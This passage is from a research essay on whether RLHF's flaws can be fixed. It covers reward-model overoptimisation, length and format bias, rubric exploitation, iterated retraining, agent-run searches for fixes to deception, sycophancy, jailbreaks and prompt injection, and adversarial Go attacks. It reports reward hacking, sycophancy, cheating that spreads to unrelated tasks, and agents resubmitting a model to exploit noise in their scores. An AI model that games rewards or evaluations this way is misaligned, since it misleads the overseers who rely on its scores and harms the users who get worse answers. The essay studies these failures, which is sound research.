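They first tried fine-tuning on such pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons. Before fine-tuning, a Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters failed to prefer the good answer in 46.8% of the targeted test pairs. Fine-tuning reduced this only to 41.6%, and raising the number of ordinary comparisons per hacked pair from three to five did not change the rate.

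Their own method changes only the last step of the reward model, which computes a score $r = w^\top h$ from a vector $h$ representing the answer and a fixed weight vector $w$. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the difference in $h$ between the hacked and good answers in training pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. They then subtracted from $w$ the part that lay along the resulting directions. The Skywork model's failure rate fell to 14.5%. Across eight reward models, this edit beat the better of the two fine-tuning mixtures by an average of 13.7 points.

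An experimenter who had tried only fine-tuning could easily have mistaken a limit of fine-tuning for a limit of the reward model. The edit made three of the eight models slightly less accurate on flaws it didn't target, by up to 1.9 points. The figures also come from prepared pairs, and optimising a policy against the edited reward model might expose other weaknesses. The fix stayed within RLHF, because the reward model still learned from preferences and people had reviewed the new legal pairs.

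### Ensembles of reward models

Other fixes address overoptimisation in general. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, so that a policy would find it harder to exploit the errors of any one of them. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- Mean optimisation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score.
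- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, which penalizes answers that the reward models disagree about.

If all five reward models give one answer a score of 2, while four give another answer a 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it an 8, the second answer has the higher average, 2.4 to 2. The first answer ranks higher by lowest score, 2 to 1, and by uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$, 2 to about −1.5.

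With best-of-N sampling, neither of the two cautious methods showed any overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. Averaging did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, and it didn't notably reduce gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced gold reward considerably. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

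Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases. This is probably because all the reward models start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so they share some errors, which an ensemble can't correct.

But other fixes still helped when enlarging the ensemble no longer did. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results on top of the ensemble, and the small KL penalty removed the remaining overoptimisation. These unrelated fixes therefore didn't all stop at the same level. Overoptimisation was tractable within RLHF over the range that Coste and colleagues tested, with simulated raters who made only random errors.

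### Retraining the reward model for four rounds

Because strong optimisation leads the policy to answers that the original comparisons don't cover, developers often collect new comparisons and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how far this goes. Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
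2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, always from the same starting checkpoint.
4. They optimised a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The researchers varied what carried over between rounds. They trained the reward model on the newest comparisons only, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. They used the newest reward model alone or combined it with earlier ones. The policy started each round from the supervised fine-tuned model, the previous policy, or a blend of earlier policies. They ran eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

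In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward even at large distances, whichever comparisons the reward model had learned from. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, and continuing from the previous policy worked worst because a policy that had overoptimised in an early round didn't recover.

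For most methods the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four under every design choice. This looks like a floor, and seeing it under so many variations is better evidence of one than a plateau in a single method would be. But all the variations used the same kind of fix, and the experiment gives several reasons to think that other changes would reduce the remaining overoptimisation.

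Each round added 1,000 comparisons to a growing total, so the second round doubled the data while the fourth increased it by only a third. If gains grow with the square root of the logarithm of the data, as in the law of Aouad and colleagues, the three extra rounds would add about 4.9%, 2.8% and 1.9% of the first round's gain. The improvement would appear to level off even though it had no ceiling. Doubling the total in every round would be a better test. The newer comparisons also helped because they covered what the policy had recently learned to write. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better in round four than in round one.

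The KL penalty was also very weak. Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001, while Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation in their ensembles with one a hundred times larger. A stronger penalty might have removed the remaining overoptimisation with little loss of performance, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. The larger reward models did consistently better, and the gain was greatest when the researchers combined reward models from several rounds. Combining the smaller models had worked less well than keeping all the comparisons, but combining the larger ones worked nearly as well. The level at which improvement stopped therefore depended on the size of the reward model, which developers can increase.

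One finding does point to a persistent problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, so each new reward model was less reliable on answers unlike those it had learned from. Further rounds would still count as RLHF and might keep the problem below the tolerance without eliminating it.

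### Agents that search for fixes

If a handful of fixes fail, there may still be a better one that no one has tried. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for many more fixes. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model has to process). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use one GPU for about half an hour. Each search lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents could see one another's results.

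Their measure is the closed fraction, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that passes 60% of a benchmark before training and 80% afterwards has halved its failure rate, from 40% to 20%. Measuring the reduction as a proportion makes it easier to compare failures that start at different rates.

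Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. Closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline. The measure therefore penalises methods that fix one version of a failure and ignore the others.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. The selected methods improved the audit scores for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.

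Optimising against several benchmarks proved essential. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two related benchmarks they hadn't used, so the model got worse on one of them. Three teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. A developer who watches one benchmark may therefore believe that a failure is nearly solved when the fix has only improved performance on that benchmark.

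### How much remained

The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, leaving about 18%, while the best method for sycophancy scored 26.4%, leaving about 74%. The sycophancy results also varied widely by benchmark. The winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the figure for deception was 85%, while human researchers closed 20%. Someone who had tried only the human ideas might have concluded that deception was very hard to reduce. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to test or revise it. But it shows how much the conclusion that nothing works can depend on how long people have searched.

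The agents' scores are also somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. A few agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting the same model. The held-out benchmarks test the top-ranked methods more cleanly because they were not used in the ranking. However, the researchers used held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for the audits and the larger models, so the audits are more neutral evidence about those choices.

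The fixes may have degraded capabilities, although Anthropic says they worked without doing so. According to the paper, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The capability check rejected a fix only if the decline was statistically significant, which at this sample size meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Where the searches levelled off

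Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks on the leaderboard to see whether better benchmark scores kept bringing better behaviour. Petri's scale runs from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst). For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middle-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The winner improved on the middle-ranked method by only 0.4 points, but that was about a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. For deception, the winner scored 5.7, slightly worse than a middle-ranked method's 5.4, so there was no sign of further improvement.

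The researchers offer three explanations. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models and short training runs may have reached their limit, or the returns may be logarithmic and only look flat. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. More benchmarks, larger models and longer training would each test one of them.

The number of attempts also overstates how varied the search was. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. A plateau after 150 variations on one idea is a floor for that idea. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the sycophancy search with some techniques forbidden:

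| Techniques allowed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

Each search included at least 150 proposals. An experimenter who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have seen scores stall at around 5%, although another technique could raise them to more than 25%. These were single runs on one small model, so the small difference between the first two rows means little. The gap between supervised fine-tuning and the rest is much larger.

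The clearest evidence that further improvements take increasing effort comes from a separate experiment on the open model GLM-4-32B. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Their score combined the share of behaviours that improved with the geometric mean of those improvements. It reached 17.1 after one day, 18.3 by the third day and 21.6 on the last. The agents also found a method that scored 48.0, but the researchers' rules excluded it because the resulting model refused too many reasonable requests.

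| Share of the original gap remaining | Best permitted method | Excluded method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uplift (help with causing harm) | 90.6% | 56.8% |
| Misinformation | 88.2% | 82.2% |
| Self-harm | 86.7% | 42.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 83.3% | 35.5% |
| Deception | 77.1% | 51.4% |
| Harassment or hate | 67.5% | 11.7% |
| Child safety | 62.2% | 69.1% |
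| Concealing uncertainty | 57.5% | 26.3% |
| Sexual content | 46.3% | 23.3% |

Every method that scored between these two failed the same check on refusals. In a parallel run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the best permitted score came on the third day, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. All twelve rejected methods with higher scores made that model refuse too much. This fits the pattern of a fundamental limitation, in which further reductions cause increasing harm elsewhere. The evidence is only modest, because Chen and colleagues describe 21.6 as the point where a week of searching stopped and think a method without this drawback may exist.

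A final experiment allows a rough comparison of two very different fixes. After training on about 2,400 examples assembled by Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are fairly close, as they would be if both approaches were nearing a common limit. But 65% is unlikely to be the most Sonnet 5 could have achieved, because it searched for only about 60 hours and could change the training data but not the training method.

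### Whether the successful fixes were still RLHF

Most of the agents' fixes were not RLHF under the narrow boundary. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning and 28% mainly used preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning was rare, partly because each attempt had only half an hour. Even when they used preference optimisation, the agents typically built the pairs from templates and the model's own answers and used rules to decide which answer was better, so nobody judged the answers one by one.

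The study therefore shows that training can greatly reduce some of these failures, but not that better RLHF would do so. The failures could still be fundamental limitations of RLHF, but the results aren't evidence of that either, because the agents never compared their methods with RLHF using human raters.

An experimenter could make that comparison by reusing the pairs from one of the successful preference methods. In an example from the paper, one answer keeps the model's original position after a user objects and the other gives in. Raters would choose between the answers without seeing the rule's label, and the experimenter would train one model on their choices and another on the rule's labels. If both models improve equally, the fix also works within RLHF. If the model trained on human choices improves less, the experimenter can give the raters more time or access to sources and repeat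 the test. The failure would begin to look fundamental only if raters with this help still chose the wrong answers and the model trained on the rule's labels still improved more.

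## Testing whether a patched problem returns in another form

Even when a targeted fix removes a failure, the policy may learn something else that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers that look thorough, and the policy learns to write long answers. The developers penalise length, and the policy switches to short answers full of headings and bullet points, which look just as thorough and are no more useful. If the developers measured only length, they would conclude that they had solved the problem.

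If reward hacking is fundamental, as Casper and colleagues argue, each patch should mostly replace one form of it with another. If it is tractable, the new forms should become rarer or less harmful until they fall below the tolerance.

### What counts as reappearance

A failure has reappeared in another form only if all of the following are true:

- The patched behaviour is gone, or rare enough to meet the tolerance.
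- A different behaviour earns reward through the same gap between the proxy and the truth.
- That behaviour appeared, or became more common, after the patch.

Several other results look similar:

| What happened | How it differs from reappearance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete patch | The original behaviour survives at a lower rate, or where the patch didn't reach | Answers are short in chat but still far too long in reports |
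| Older failure, newly noticed | The other behaviour was just as common before the patch | The policy always overused bullet points, but nobody had counted them |
| Unrelated failure | The other behaviour doesn't exploit the same gap | Answers contain more spelling mistakes, which earn no reward |

Only reappearance is evidence that patching moves the problem around. An incomplete patch may just need a better version of the same patch.

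It is hardest to check whether two behaviours exploit the same gap. One method is to rewrite answers so that a single trait changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to make an answer vaguer, or to make a vague answer more precise at roughly the same length. If adding only bullet points raises an answer's proxy reward but not its gold reward, training rewards the policy for using them. If one repair to the reward model stops it from overrating both length and bullet points, the two errors probably share a cause.

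### Running the experiment

1. Train policies against the unpatched reward model with several random seeds, and record the rate of every type of failure.
2. Patch the reward model against one type.
3. Train new policies against the patched reward model, from the same starting model and up to the same KL budget. The earlier policies serve as the unpatched control.
4. Search both groups with the same fixed tests and the same number of open-ended audits, in which people or AI agents look for failures that nobody has listed. The auditors shouldn't know which policies had the patch.
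5. Compare the rate of each type, and the share of answers with any failure at all.

The results might look like this (invented numbers):

| Failure | Unpatched control | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | 20% | 1% |
| Needless lists | 3% | 9% |
| Invented sources | 6% | 6% |
| Any failure | 26% | 15% |

The patch removed 95% of the length problem, but the share of answers with any failure fell by only 42%. The lists are the original problem returning if they exploit the same gap as length did. The invented sources predate the patch, but without the control, an experimenter who first looked for them after the patch might have blamed it.

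The KL divergence of an answer adds up over its words, so a policy that writes short answers may use less of the budget for the same change in style. Comparing the policies at several budgets guards against this. The patch may also have simply slowed training down. To check for this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the training reward and the gap between the judge that supplies it and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps.

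Automated tools can help with the open-ended search for exploits. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate exploits, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Experimenters who want to know every gap in advance can plant the gaps themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that injects known biases into an AI judge. An experimenter could test directly for reappearance by planting two biases, patching one and watching whether the policy moves to the other.

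### Estimating whether new forms are running out

Audits can never show that no new forms remain, but the log of failures contains a clue. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise. For a log of $N$ failures in which $N_1$ types occur exactly once,

$$P(\text{the next failure is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

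If 10 of 200 logged failures are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 5%. This estimate treats a failure removed at random from the log as if it were the next one. That failure would look new only if no other logged failure shared its type, which is true of 10 in 200. If another five types occur exactly twice, the standard error of the estimate is about 2 percentage points.

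Because the 5% is a share of failures rather than of all answers, a policy that fails on 2% of its answers would show a new type of failure in about one answer in a thousand.

The estimate assumes that failures are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Patching changes that distribution, because a policy trained against the patched reward model behaves differently. A 5% estimate from before the patch is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after it, and the experimenter should start a new log after each patch. Estimates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% after four successive patches would suggest that new forms of the problem are running out.

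A single training run can also give a misleadingly low estimate. Once a policy has converged on one exploit, it may repeat it in hundreds of answers, and $N_1/N$ will be close to zero even if the next run would converge on a different exploit. Sampling a few failures from each of many runs is safer. The estimate depends on how failures are classified, such as whether needless lists and needless tables count as one type or two, so the sorting rules should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

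### Length bias and its corrections

Length is the best-studied exploit of reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, RLHF increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on a set of synthetic conversations (RLCD) and 53% on technical questions from StackExchange. On WebGPT, a policy rewarded only for length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as one trained with the real reward model (58%). However, the AI judges may have favoured long answers.

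One of their patches was to balance the training data, so that raters preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one:

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| StackExchange | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

On StackExchange the patch worked. The policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons, despite the reward model's lower accuracy. On WebGPT the patch removed the bias but also nearly everything else the reward model had learned, leaving its accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RLCD the patch was incomplete.

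*ODIN* (2024) corrects for length within the reward model, which learns two scores, one that follows length and one that doesn't. Policy training uses only the second. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on unseen comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar lengths, people preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model.

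Even so, the correction was less complete than the correlation suggests. The new reward model agreed with raters on 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so the reward model must still have chosen the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 78% before the correction. The correlation probably doesn't show this because it pools answers to different prompts. Some of the longer answers will have been better, so not all of the 73% is bias.

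Patches can also be incomplete because they treat the effect of length on reward as linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measured this effect and found it nonlinear, so subtracting a fixed amount per word will correct too much at some lengths and too little at others.

### Did length bias turn into format bias?

Researchers later found that reward models also favour certain formats and styles. Most of the evidence doesn't support reading this history as one problem returning in a new form after each patch. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in leading reward models, in GPT-4 and in human raters. The human raters showed this bias without any patch, so it is probably an older failure that researchers noticed late. Format bias is also easy to create by accident,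 since adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant bias.

The same caution applies to the two newly identified biases that *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports, towards answers in certain positions and towards the writing styles of particular language models. We would need to know that they grew after a patch to call them reappearances. Length bias is still common where nobody corrects it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.488.

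Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They added a length penalty to RLHF, and the answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They argue that removing one bias can redirect optimisation towards others correlated with it. Developers can miss this when they test a patch on a fixed set of answers, because the policy writes different ones after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing on the trained policy's own answers and tracking several biases at once.

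The length penalty itself could also explain the overconfidence. Caveats take up space, so the penalty rewards leaving them out, even if the reward model has no preference for confident answers. The overconfidence would then be a side effect of the patch, and the remedy might be a gentler penalty. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could use the original reward model to score confident and cautious versions of the same answer at equal length. If the confident versions score higher when they are wrong, the policy is exploiting another flaw in the reward model.

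*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closest to the full procedure. The researchers listed the exploits that a policy had learned, retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer contained at least one of them, and trained a new policy against it. The new policy's benchmark scores again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of its exploits differed from the earlier ones.

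The problem seems to have returned in another form, but a second run against the old reward model might also have produced different exploits. Several runs against each model would show how much of the change was due to the patch. The paper concludes that developers need to find and penalise exploits during training, which takes fewer resources than retraining the reward model. This is a faster form of repeated patching, so its success would count against the view that patching can't work.

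The reward-model edit by Liu and colleagues shows why it is useful to record each type of flaw separately. Average accuracy on untargeted flaws fell only slightly, but in two of the models, accuracy on polished answers with hidden errors fell by 4.7 points, or about 9 of 193 pairs. That drop could be harmless, or it could be a weakness that a policy would exploit next.

### Rubrics exploited and repaired

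Rubrics might be harder to exploit than a general score, because a judge checks each criterion separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and science questions. AI judges applied the rubrics, so this was not RLHF under the narrow boundary. The researchers trained the same model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and used three leading models as the reference.

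The exploitation rate is the share of newly satisfied criteria, weighted by importance, that the training judge accepted and all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, it rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and mistook a related topic for the right one. Replacing the judge therefore fixed only part of the problem.

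Another problem remained even when the judge applied the rubric well. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising faults.

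This problem was already present with the weak judge, and switching to the strong judge reduced it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, so the problem isn't a new exploit that appeared once the better judge had closed off the old ones. On science questions, the loss shrank from 1.65 to 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues had only one training run for each setting, but the direction was the same in both subjects.

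The obvious next patch is to repair the rubrics before training begins, as *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. One AI agent writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another agent then revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

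The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals, and the number of criteria barely increased. When the researchers trained three models with different kinds of rubric, the repaired ones gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjusted for length or style.

Accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, which Yang and colleagues interpret as convergence. That is plausible, but the attacker was a language model following instructions, and it may have stopped finding new exploits while the rubrics still had gaps. Reinforcement learning makes far more attempts and keeps whatever scores well. A better test would train policies on the original and repaired rubrics, log their failures, and check whether the repaired rubrics lead to types of failure that the original ones didn't.

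### When cheating spreads to other tasks

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) shows why the search must cover more than one kind of task. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began misbehaving in unrelated situations. Ordinary safety training reportedly helped more in chat than in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps using software tools.

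By the strict definition, this patch was incomplete, because the model still misbehaved in settings the safety training hadn't covered. Auditors who only chatted with the model could have concluded that the problem was fixed. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting reportedly helped more. The remaining problem was therefore tractable to some extent, although it began with automatically graded programming tasks rather than human judgements.

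### Hardening Go programs

The clearest attempts to eliminate every form of a failure come from the board game Go, where the winner is indisputable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that win more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, although amateurs can beat the attackers. In the main attack, called "cyclic", KataGo forms a ring of stones and does not detect that its opponent is about to capture the ring.

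Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each defended program. Searching more positions per move makes a program stronger, and about 64 are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Defence | Result against the original attack | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training | Never lost | Lost 91% of games at 512 positions per move; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
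| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent at most | Lost 81% at 512 positions and, to a different attacker, 42% at 65,536 |
| A different neural network design | Lost 2.5% at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

All three defences would have looked successful if each had been tested only against the original attack. Most of the new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The program had therefore learned to handle particular positions without learning the general idea, which left the defences incomplete.

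The exception is the attack that won 91% of games against KataGo after its developer's patch. It involves no ring, and instead tricks the program into giving away two stones that it can't safely win back. This is a new form, but it counts as a reappearance only if the unpatched program is less vulnerable to it. Playing the same attacker against both versions would show whether it is.

### Whether repeated patching can converge

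Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a full defence. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways to find varied attacks might make a full defence possible. The results also showed signs of progress. At 4,096 positions per move, the original attacker had beaten the undefended program in 97% of games, while an attacker trained from an early starting point against the final program won only 4%. But the last attacker from the nine rounds did much better, so the apparent progress depends a lot on which attacker is used.

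In RLHF, the reward model corresponds to the Go program and the policy to the attacker. This is encouraging in one way, because developers control the attacker. They can stop training early or keep to a KL budget, so the reward model only has to withstand a limited amount of optimisation. In the study of repeated reward-model retraining described earlier, four rounds greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

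RLHF exploits can be harder to find than attacks on a Go program. Every successful attack in Go shows up as a lost game, but developers won't know to patch an exploit that raters don't notice.

Patching one exploit can make others more common, so treating exploits like ordinary software bugs can overstate the case for convergence. When a patch removes the most rewarding exploit, training favors the next most rewarding one, however rare it used to be. If each exploit is half as common as the one before it, patching the ten most common would leave about 0.1% of the original failures, but only if the rest stayed as rare as they were. The case for convergence therefore depends on how much harm the most rewarding remaining exploit does once the policy has been trained to use it.

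An experimenter can measure this by training new policies after each of several patches, up to the same KL budget each time. If the share of answers with any failure falls from 26% to 15%, 8% and 4%, while the Good-Turing estimate falls and new exploits take more optimisation to reach, patching is converging and the limitation looks tractable. If the share stays near 26% while the exploits keep changing, the patches are only replacing old failures with new ones. None of the RLHF studies above followed new forms of failure through enough rounds to show which outcome is typical.

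## Combining the tests: sycophancy as a worked case

Each of the five tests can mislead on its own, because other causes can produce the same result:

| Test | If the limitation is fundamental | If it is tractable | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | The failure rate levels off above the tolerance | It keeps falling until it meets the tolerance | A small reward model or a fixed KL budget can also flatten the curve |
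| Better raters | Even the best-supported raters approve failures, and more often after RLHF | Their judgements bring the rate below the tolerance | Raters may have lacked ordinary information, or an AI assistant may have done the judging |
| Larger models | The rate rises while the raters stay the same | It holds steady or falls | Larger models often come with different training and harder test questions |
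| Targeted fixes | Unrelated fixes stall at the same level or do growing harm elsewhere | Fixes keep removing a similar share of failures | The fixes may all rest on one idea, or the answer key may contain errors |
| Return in another form | The total rate stays about the same while the forms change | New forms become rarer or milder | The "new" form may be older than the patch |

### Why five results are not five votes

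Suppose all five tests point to a fundamental limitation, and each result is three times as likely if the limitation is fundamental as if it is tractable. If the results were independent, they would multiply the odds of "fundamental" by $3^5$, or 243, which would raise an initial probability of 20% to 98%.

But a single bias that raters share could cause all five results. More comparisons would repeat the bias, modest help for the raters might leave it intact, and a larger model could learn it more accurately. Fixes that rely on the same raters would stall, and a patched policy would exploit the bias in another way. Suppose 90% of fundamental limitations and 30% of tractable ones involve such a bias, and the five results always occur with the bias and never without it. Together, the five results then multiply the odds that the limitation is fundamental by only three, so the person who started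 at 20% should end at 43%.

The tests can also share a measurement error. If the same AI judge grades every experiment and overlooks polite agreement, all five results will look too favourable.

It therefore helps experimenters to look for the cause first, then run a test whose result they can't already predict from it. Once they know that ordinary raters share a bias, they can expect improvement to level off as they collect more comparisons from those raters, so seeing it happen adds little. Trying raters who may not have the bias could change the verdict.

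### How optimisation increases sycophancy

Casper and colleagues listed sycophancy as both fundamental and tractable, so its cause matters to the verdict. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes sycophancy worse. They use the usual RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

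Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for an answer that doesn't. For any prompt, the change in the probability of agreement is

$$P_{\beta}(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

The covariance and the average are both over answers from the base policy, the model before RLHF. The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones.

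In an invented example, the base policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten corrections are dull and have a reward of 0, while one in ten is excellent and has a reward of 3.

| $\beta$ | Average weight of agreeing answers | Average weight of corrections | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 23% |
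| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 19% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 4% |

Agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections (1 versus 0.3), so gentle optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. Harder optimisation makes it less sycophantic, because the few excellent corrections then make up most of its answers. The opposite could happen if the rare excellent answers were flattering ones. An experimenter who tests only one KL budget could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

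The starting rate matters too. If the base policy agreed only 1% of the time, optimisation with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise this to 1.2%. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, which depends on how an answer's reward ranks rather than how large it is.

#### From raters' choices to the reward

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there are unlimited comparisons, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections equals

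$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correction. A positive $B$ means that gentle optimisation will increase sycophancy. More comparisons from the same raters can't prevent this, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

Experimenters need several judgements of each pair to find the sign of $B$, because it depends on how strong each preference is as well as how often the agreeing answer wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections.

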